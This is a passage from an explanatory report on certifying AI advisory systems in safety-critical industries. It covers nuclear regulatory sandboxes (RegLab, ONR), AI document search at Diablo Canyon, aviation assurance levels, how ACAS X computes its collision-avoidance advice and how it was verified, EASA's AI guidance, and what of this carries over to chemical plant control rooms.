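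The chart is less helpful if the owner enters the level of autonomy in the specification rather than the level in actual use, because operators in the control room may accept advice without reading it. The principles are not binding and set no numerical limits, so two engineers could place the same advisory system in different parts of the chart.

### RegLab's hypothetical anomaly detector

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators examine a new technology together before anyone applies for permission to use it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs an international sandbox called RegLab, with participants from regulators and technical organisations in Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States. Sefta and Smeatham (2025) stress in *International Regulatory Sandbox* that a sandbox does not offer a short cut through regulation, change the rules permanently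 or endorse a product.

The first full RegLab exercise ran from August to October 2025, and the NEA released its report in 2026. Participants considered a hypothetical AI system that would detect anomalies in a nuclear plant's data in real time. They wrote a mock case for its safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, then examined the case in two workshops. Nobody built or tested a detector, so the exercise shows which arguments experts would accept but not how well such a detector would work.

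According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, project participants thought a detector could improve safety margins, reveal deviations early and reduce costs. But they concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety stakes are high. They wanted AI systems to provide justifications that people can quantify and audit, and they still regarded defence in depth as the foundation.

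A good explanation can help an engineer reject a false warning, but a detector gives no explanation for a fault it misses.

The detector's reliability matters more if an owner uses it to justify running closer to the plant's limits, a possibility the participants discussed. At the example chemical reactor, the mixture takes at least 30 minutes to warm from 150 °C to the trip temperature. Suppose the owner installs a detector and raises the normal temperature to 155 °C, which leaves 25 minutes. If the detector spots a cooling fault at once, the operator has all 25 minutes to respond, instead of the 15 between the alarm and the trip. If it misses the fault, the plant trips five minutes sooner than it would have from 150 °C, because the owner gave up part of the safety margin on the assumption that the detector works.

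Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the participants' suggestions for such cases. Fixed rules or a physics model could confirm the AI's output, or the AI could supplement a conventional analysis. The participants also suggested independent checks on the data and tight limits that keep the AI within the conditions it was trained for. Regulators might also gain access to live plant data, but participants worried this could shift legal responsibility. If an inspector can see the same warning as the crew and does nothing, the plant's owner might later argue that the regulator shared the blame.

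The participants recommended working groups on testing standards, the practical boundaries of AI, and training for developers and nuclear staff. Further exercises in 2026 and 2027 are due to cover AI in operational support, safety cases and cyber security.

### The British sandbox

ONR published the results of a British sandbox in April 2026. Over seven months, it worked with other regulators and four nuclear companies on two uses of AI to analyse images. Both used narrow models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning.

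One use of AI is inspecting welds, where a missed defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material. One AI component sorts radiographs into those with and without defects, and another decides which defects need action. A radiographer then reviews every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard, a 90 per cent probability of detecting an actionable defect at 95 per cent confidence. A system could meet this target by finding 29 out of 29 defects, according to the formula for failure-free tests.

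Sampling the cleared films gives limited protection. Suppose 100 films in 10,000 contain actionable defects and the system misses 10 of them. If the radiographer re-examines 5 per cent of the cleared films, the chance of including at least one of those 10 is only about 40 per cent. Sampling can show that the system is getting worse, but another safeguard is needed to prevent leaks from missed defects. The developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the test results do not show how often the system would flag a sound weld.

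The other use is nuclear waste handling, for which the companies proposed two applications. In one, a model watches video of falling drops of sludge, estimates how runny the sludge is and advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. Using sets of three helps less if the same poor lighting distorts every drop in a set. In the other application, a model picks out particular waste items, and a separate gamma detector without AI checks their radioactivity. The model currently detects about 80 per cent of the items, and a gamma check on those it picks out cannot by itself catch the rest. The present manual process sends no items to the wrong place, and the companies want to maintain that while working faster.

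ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would be incompatible with existing rules. It based this finding on limited information about the two proposals, and said the finding is not a formal regulatory position. A separate, independent team will assess any real application, and the result will depend on the detailed design and the evidence. An owner therefore cannot cite the sandbox as approval, even for a system that inspects welds.

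ONR appears less strict about updates than Adelard, which expects to revalidate a model completely after almost any change to its data or training. ONR says that not every change needs full revalidation and wants a way to judge which changes matter. The two views are compatible if the change is to something around the model, such as a camera's power supply, but Adelard's view is safer after retraining.

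### How far the findings apply to control rooms

The two sandboxes cover tasks that differ from control-room advice in what the AI produces and in what can catch a mistake.

| Use | Output | What can catch a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | A label for each film | A radiographer, who sees all films with actionable defects and a sample of the rest |
| Sludge handling | A number for runniness | Qualified staff, who decide how far to fill the container |
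| Waste sorting | The identity of an item | A gamma detector, for items the model picks out |
| RegLab's detector | A warning of abnormal data | Rules or a physics model, if the owner adds them |
| Alarm adviser at the example reactor | A diagnosis and a recommendation | An operator with 15 minutes, then the trip |

ONR notes that a model that looks for defects in radiographs is easier to check than generative AI that serves several purposes. Image models have a small set of possible answers, unlike a language model that explains alarms. An operator facing a runaway reaction also has no time to get a second opinion, whereas a radiographer can re-examine a doubtful film the next day.

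RegLab's detector is the closest to a control room because it works with live data. But a detector only flags possible problems, whereas an adviser recommends what to do about them. Even a correct warning can lead to bad advice, as with the leaking drum in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation.

ONR says that moving an AI system to a new use requires reexamining its safety case, and that less of the earlier learning may apply if people depend more on the AI there. Some lessons should still apply to control rooms. Owners need enough expertise to question their suppliers, because they remain legally accountable for safety. They also need to maintain their staff's skills. They can start with strict controls and relax them only as evidence accumulates, although this would be slow for an alarm adviser.

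### Diablo Canyon and the limits of deployment

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses an AI tool for document search, a task far removed from operating decisions. In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced the installation of its Neutron Enterprise software there. World Nuclear News reports that this was said to be the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The software converts scanned pages into text, finds relevant passages and uses a language model to help staff work with them. The plant's owner, PG&E, wants to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

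An engineer might use an AI tool that searches plant records to find every earlier repair of a particular valve. The engineer can then open the original records, decide what they mean and put any proposed change through the plant's normal procedure. The tool does not choose a reactor setting or tell the crew how to respond to an alarm. It can still contribute to a mistake, for instance if it misreads a pressure limit on a faded scan and the engineer does not check the original.

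Critics doubt that the use of AI will remain so narrow. In The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society accepted that AI can make document retrieval more efficient, but said she did not trust it to "stop there". Her concern is reasonable, because Atomic Canyon has since expanded from one plant to the whole US fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the company developed and validated its fleetwide assistant, NIVA, with three industry bodies. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was an early user.

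The planned troubleshooting assistant could bring AI into the control room, although NIVA's wider use does not by itself do so. The owner should repeat the 10 CFR 50.59 assessment for this new use before a shift crew uses the assistant during an upset.

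## Aviation certification

Nuclear regulators grade an advisory system by the safety function it supports, while aviation regulators grade equipment by how its failure could affect the aircraft. Aviation regulators treat wrong advice as a failure in itself. They have also approved ACAS X, which succeeds the collision-avoidance system TCAS and gives advice that no engineer wrote by hand.

### Severity and the work it requires

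Engineers assess what would happen if each aircraft function stopped or gave wrong results. The severity of the worst effect determines the software's design assurance level, from A to E. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
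| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much less safety margin, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect | None on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

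Engineers rely on stricter development work rather than a calculated failure rate for the software itself, as with systematic capability in IEC 61508. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independent checks on 30 objectives rather than 18.

Testing also becomes stricter at higher levels. Suppose a program blocks a command if the aircraft is low and already descending. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also include a case where the command is blocked and one where it is allowed, which takes two tests. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three. This kind of coverage is almost useless for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because a single input runs nearly every line of its arithmetic.

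All this work depends on the initial grade. With MCAS on the 737 MAX, critics argue that Boeing set it one step too low.

### Why wrong advice can be worse than none

Regulators have treated wrong commands from the collision-avoidance system TCAS as hazardous, which calls for Level B software, and loss of the system as much less serious. This is because a wrong command, such as to descend towards another aircraft, may cause a collision, whereas a crew alerted that the system has failed can still rely on air traffic control and their own eyes.

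The grade depends on how soon the crew would notice the error and what they would have done by then. If a tool suggests the wrong radio frequency, the crew usually just has to make a second call. Controllers face the same problem, because a controller sees no reason to act if an aid shows two aircraft five miles apart when they are two miles apart.

Since the Überlingen collision, pilots have had to follow a TCAS command over a controller's instruction. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) adds that controllers must stop giving separation instructions once a crew reports that it is responding to a TCAS command. The designers of TCAS assumed that the pilot would respond after five seconds, which leaves no time to check the advice. For grading purposes, such a command is therefore very close to automatic control, even though the pilot moves the controls.

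### How ACAS X computes its advice

TCAS uses hand-written rules. Simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their crews respond. But it gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and small changes to its rules can have effects that are hard to predict. The FAA therefore began supporting ACAS X in the early 2010s.

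ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs. Katz and colleagues, who include some of its designers, describe how a computer fills in the table for climb and descend commands:

1. The designers describe an encounter with five quantities: the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. They divide these into a finite grid of states.
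2. For each state and each possible piece of advice, a model gives the probability of every next state. It allows for slow pilots and for random accelerations by the other aircraft.
3. The designers set a large cost for a collision and small costs for giving, strengthening or reversing advice.
4. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, using the costs it has already calculated.

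If s is the present state, a the advice and s′ a possible next state, the stored cost is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of the next state, and the minimum is the cost of the best advice in that state.

In an invented example, a collision has a cost of 1,000 and any advice has a cost of 1. One step before closest approach, the chance of a collision is 2 per cent with no advice and 0.1 per cent with a climb, so the stored costs are 20 and 2. One step earlier, the aircraft have a 30 per cent chance of reaching that state and otherwise pass safely. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, while advising at once has a cost of at least 1, so ACAS X would wait. This avoids an unnecessary alert 70 per cent of the time but leaves a collision risk of 3 in 10,000.

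In flight, the sensors never give the exact state. ACAS X weights the stored costs by the probability of each state and picks the advice with the lowest average. Suppose the other aircraft is probably slightly below, but may be slightly above:

| Advice | Cost if it is below (60%) | Cost if it is above (40%) | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 32 |
| Climb | 2 | 61 | 25.6 |
| Descend | 51 | 3 | 31.8 |

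ACAS X would advise a climb, although this has a 40 per cent chance of being the wrong direction. If both aircraft carry such equipment, one leads and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", so they do not choose the same direction.

### Simulation and flight tests

A table can be optimal for a model that does not match real traffic. The designers therefore tested ACAS X with separate encounter models, based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. These models capture patterns such as faster flight at higher altitudes and generate new encounters with the same statistics.

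The main measure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If the probability is 1 in a billion per encounter, direct simulation needs billions of runs. Analysts can reduce the number of runs by generating dangerous encounters more often and correcting the result. If they make a certain kind of encounter 1,000 times as common, they count each near-collision in it as one thousandth of a near-collision.

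Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. Like red-teaming, it finds failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

The designers spent 15 months tuning the system, alternating between simulating it and changing it. In two flight campaigns, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems. A nine-month trial across the United States then led to changes in the traffic warnings and the software that tracks other aircraft.

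RTCA, the American body that publishes technical standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

### What the formal analysis found

A mathematical proof can cover every encounter that meets its assumptions, whereas simulation covers only a sample. For example, two aircraft might be flying level at the same height when one receives a command to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches its climb rate 3.1 seconds later, having gained 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to gain 100 feet in total. A command that comes less than about 10.6 seconds before the aircraft meet is therefore too late to separate them by 100 feet.

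In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues derived safe regions for ACAS X's commands and proved them correct with a theorem-proving program. They compared these regions with the table in a development version of ACAS X. In some states, the table's advice could lead to a near-collision even if the pilot responded as assumed and the other aircraft kept a steady course.

Some of these conflicts may have been errors. Others may result from the method, because a table that minimises average cost can accept a rare collision in exchange for far fewer alerts. The proof does not show which are which, so someone has to examine each case and decide whether to change the table. Unlike an average collision rate from simulation, the analysis identified specific states for the designers to examine.

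Assuming that the other aircraft holds a steady course was a serious limitation. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which both aircraft can choose their manoeuvres.

### Why tables were easier to approve than networks

The ACAS X table is easier to certify than a neural network, although it is no easier to interpret. Nobody can explain why one of its millions of values is 2 and another is 51.

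The standard gives manufacturers the table and the code that uses it, so they only have to show that their equipment looks up and combines the numbers correctly. This is ordinary software, which they can trace and test under DO-178C. Engineers can also check every entry in the table. The software interpolates between entries, so each interpolated cost lies between those of its neighbours, although the preferred advice can still change abruptly where two costs cross. A trained network is also fixed, but its outputs have no such limit between the points that engineers have tested.

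Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues nevertheless tried to replace the tables because of their size. They trained neural networks to approximate the tables for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, which reduced the storage needed from about two gigabytes to a few megabytes. These networks became a standard test for verification tools. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to check whether the networks always gave acceptable advice within chosen ranges of inputs. Reluplex proved some properties, found inputs that violated others and ran out of time on the rest.

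Such proofs work best when the range of inputs has straight boundaries. The safe regions for ACAS X have curved boundaries, because height gained under constant acceleration grows with the square of time. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* calls this a severe limitation on verifying the networks.

In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which parts of the original table back up the networks. The hybrid saves less memory than networks alone, but regulators already know how to approve the fallback. Katz and colleagues expect networks to need new certification processes that consider the whole system around them.

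### EASA's levels and its limit on criticality

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance on such processes. EASA's levels describe how a person and an AI system share decisions and actions. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the example reactor.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | At the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps a person take in and analyse information | Marks when the water flow began to fall |
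| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps a person decide and choose an action | Recommends a water flow |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts under a person's direction and oversight | Moves the cooling valve to reach the operator's target |
| 2B: collaboration | Works with a person on a shared task | Agrees a recovery plan with the operator and carries out part of it |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person monitoring remotely | Runs the reactor while someone watches from another site |
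| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts alone | Runs the reactor with nobody watching |

EASA's 2024 concept paper classifies an AI adviser as Level 1, but this does not make it low risk. The paper treats criticality separately and limits it. At first, EASA will accept models that learn from labelled examples only at Level C or below, and models that learn without labels only at Level D. In air traffic control, it excludes labelled-example models from the two strictest of the four software assurance levels.

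If the risk of wrong collision-avoidance commands requires Level B assurance, a neural network that generates them exceeds this limit, even though a pilot carries out every command. Designers can normally lower the assurance level required of a component by adding an independent one that does the same job. EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning component, so adding a second network there would not lower the required level.

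### What EASA expects of an adviser

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a tool meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It was a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September. To illustrate EASA's expectations, suppose a similar tool recommends where to land after an engine failure.

The developer first defines an operational domain for the whole system, such as twin-engine airliners over Europe with a working weather link. The trained model needs its own, more detailed domain, which might specify the runway lengths, winds and aircraft weights that the data must cover. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving the model's domain from the system's. If the developer leaves icy runways out of the model's domain, the test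 data will probably omit them too.

An adviser with a defined domain also has to withhold advice in some dangerous situations. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington at about 300 feet. TCAS does not command manoeuvres that close to the ground, and Katz and colleagues write that it performed as intended.

Learning assurance replaces tracing each requirement to lines of code. Developers must show that the data are complete and representative, and that the model performs well on unseen data and is robust in all foreseeable conditions. This resembles the AMLAS method. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, training, validation and test data must be independent of each other, and a certified model may not keep learning in operation. Developers can retrain it offline and release the new version through a controlled change.

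EASA distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Engineers and accident investigators need details of how the model works, along with recorded data. A crew with a failed engine needs a short, timely explanation, such as "the nearest airport is closer, but its runway is 200 metres too short".

The human factors guidance covers how people and the AI work together and handle errors and failures. EASA (2026) says in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". EASA also asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Where developers cannot fully meet the assurance or human factors requirements, they must deal with the remaining risk in other ways.

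The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Requiring transparency is reasonable where the crew have time to use it. But ACAS X does not fit this principle well, because its table is opaque and pilots are safer if they follow its commands promptly. Since the crew have no time to read an explanation, testing and independent analysis matter more for ACAS X.

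### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act, which reaches aviation largely through EASA's own rules. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments, according to Ryan. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. Until final rules take effect, NPA 2025-07 shows developers what to expect but does not bind them.

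In June, EASA (2026) also proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and AI based on explicit logic. The consultation ended on 12 August.

EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a planned industry standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft was open for comment in August and September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's 2025 annual report (2026) lists the standard as under development. A separate EUROCAE report on human factors had a target of December 2026. For decision support, that report may matter as much as the standard, because a bad display can mislead a crew even when the model is correct.

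The FAA has moved more cautiously than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, proposes working within the existing safety system, introducing AI gradually, and treating models that have finished learning differently from those that continue to learn. Unlike EASA's roadmap, it sets no dates, as Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports the agency's view that aviation has no method for assuring the safety of AI. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page says that assurance of machine-learning systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. This is compatible with working within the existing safety system if the FAA keeps its severity grades for the whole aircraft and finds new kinds of evidence for the trained component.

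Manufacturers have proposed including a deep neural network in products they want to certify, without waiting for final rules. EASA then wrote a special condition, a set of extra requirements for designs that the normal rules do not cover. UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* reproduces it. A special condition gives an applicant a route to approval but is not itself an approval. The examples in EASA's concept paper, which include a visual landing guidance system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing, are not approvals either.

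Machine learning contributed indirectly to ACAS X, an approved product. Statistical models learned from radar data helped test it, but the equipment on the aircraft contains only a lookup table and conventional software.

### What carries over to industrial plants

Plant owners can follow aviation practice and grade wrong advice separately from lost advice. At the example reactor, losing the energy adviser wastes some water, but a harmful recommendation can start an upset. An owner who considers only the loss of the adviser will therefore grade it too low.

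Engineers at the reactor could also base their adviser on a similar table. If they divided the temperature into 30 steps, its rate of change into 10, and the feed and water flow into 5 each, and allowed four kinds of previous advice, there would be 30,000 states. With four possible actions in each state, the table would have 120,000 entries, which a computer could check against a heat balance in about 33 hours at one entry a second. The adviser could not discuss the alarm in plain English, but engineers could check all its advice before anyone used it. A language model could still help them write the code that fills in the table.

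The evidence is much harder to copy. Jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year, and the geometry of two aircraft on converging paths is the same everywhere. The reactor is a single vessel with its own pipework, and its cooling fails an average of once every ten years. Modellers use expert judgement where they lack data on a new type of aircraft, and engineers at the reactor would have to do the same. The table would then include their mistakes, such as assuming that the cooling jacket is free of scale.

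Plants with similar equipment could pool their experience. A hundred similar reactors would have about 10 cooling failures a year, so a shared adviser could face the 29 failures needed to support a PFD below 0.1 in about three years. Pooling is easy in aviation because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they command a manoeuvre, and safety organisations collect these reports. Chemical companies would have to agree to share records that may reveal commercial secrets. They would also have to show that their vessels are similar enough, since a small difference in cooling area can change the right advice.

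The priority that pilots give to ACAS X does not carry over. At the reactor, the written alarm procedure still comes before the adviser.
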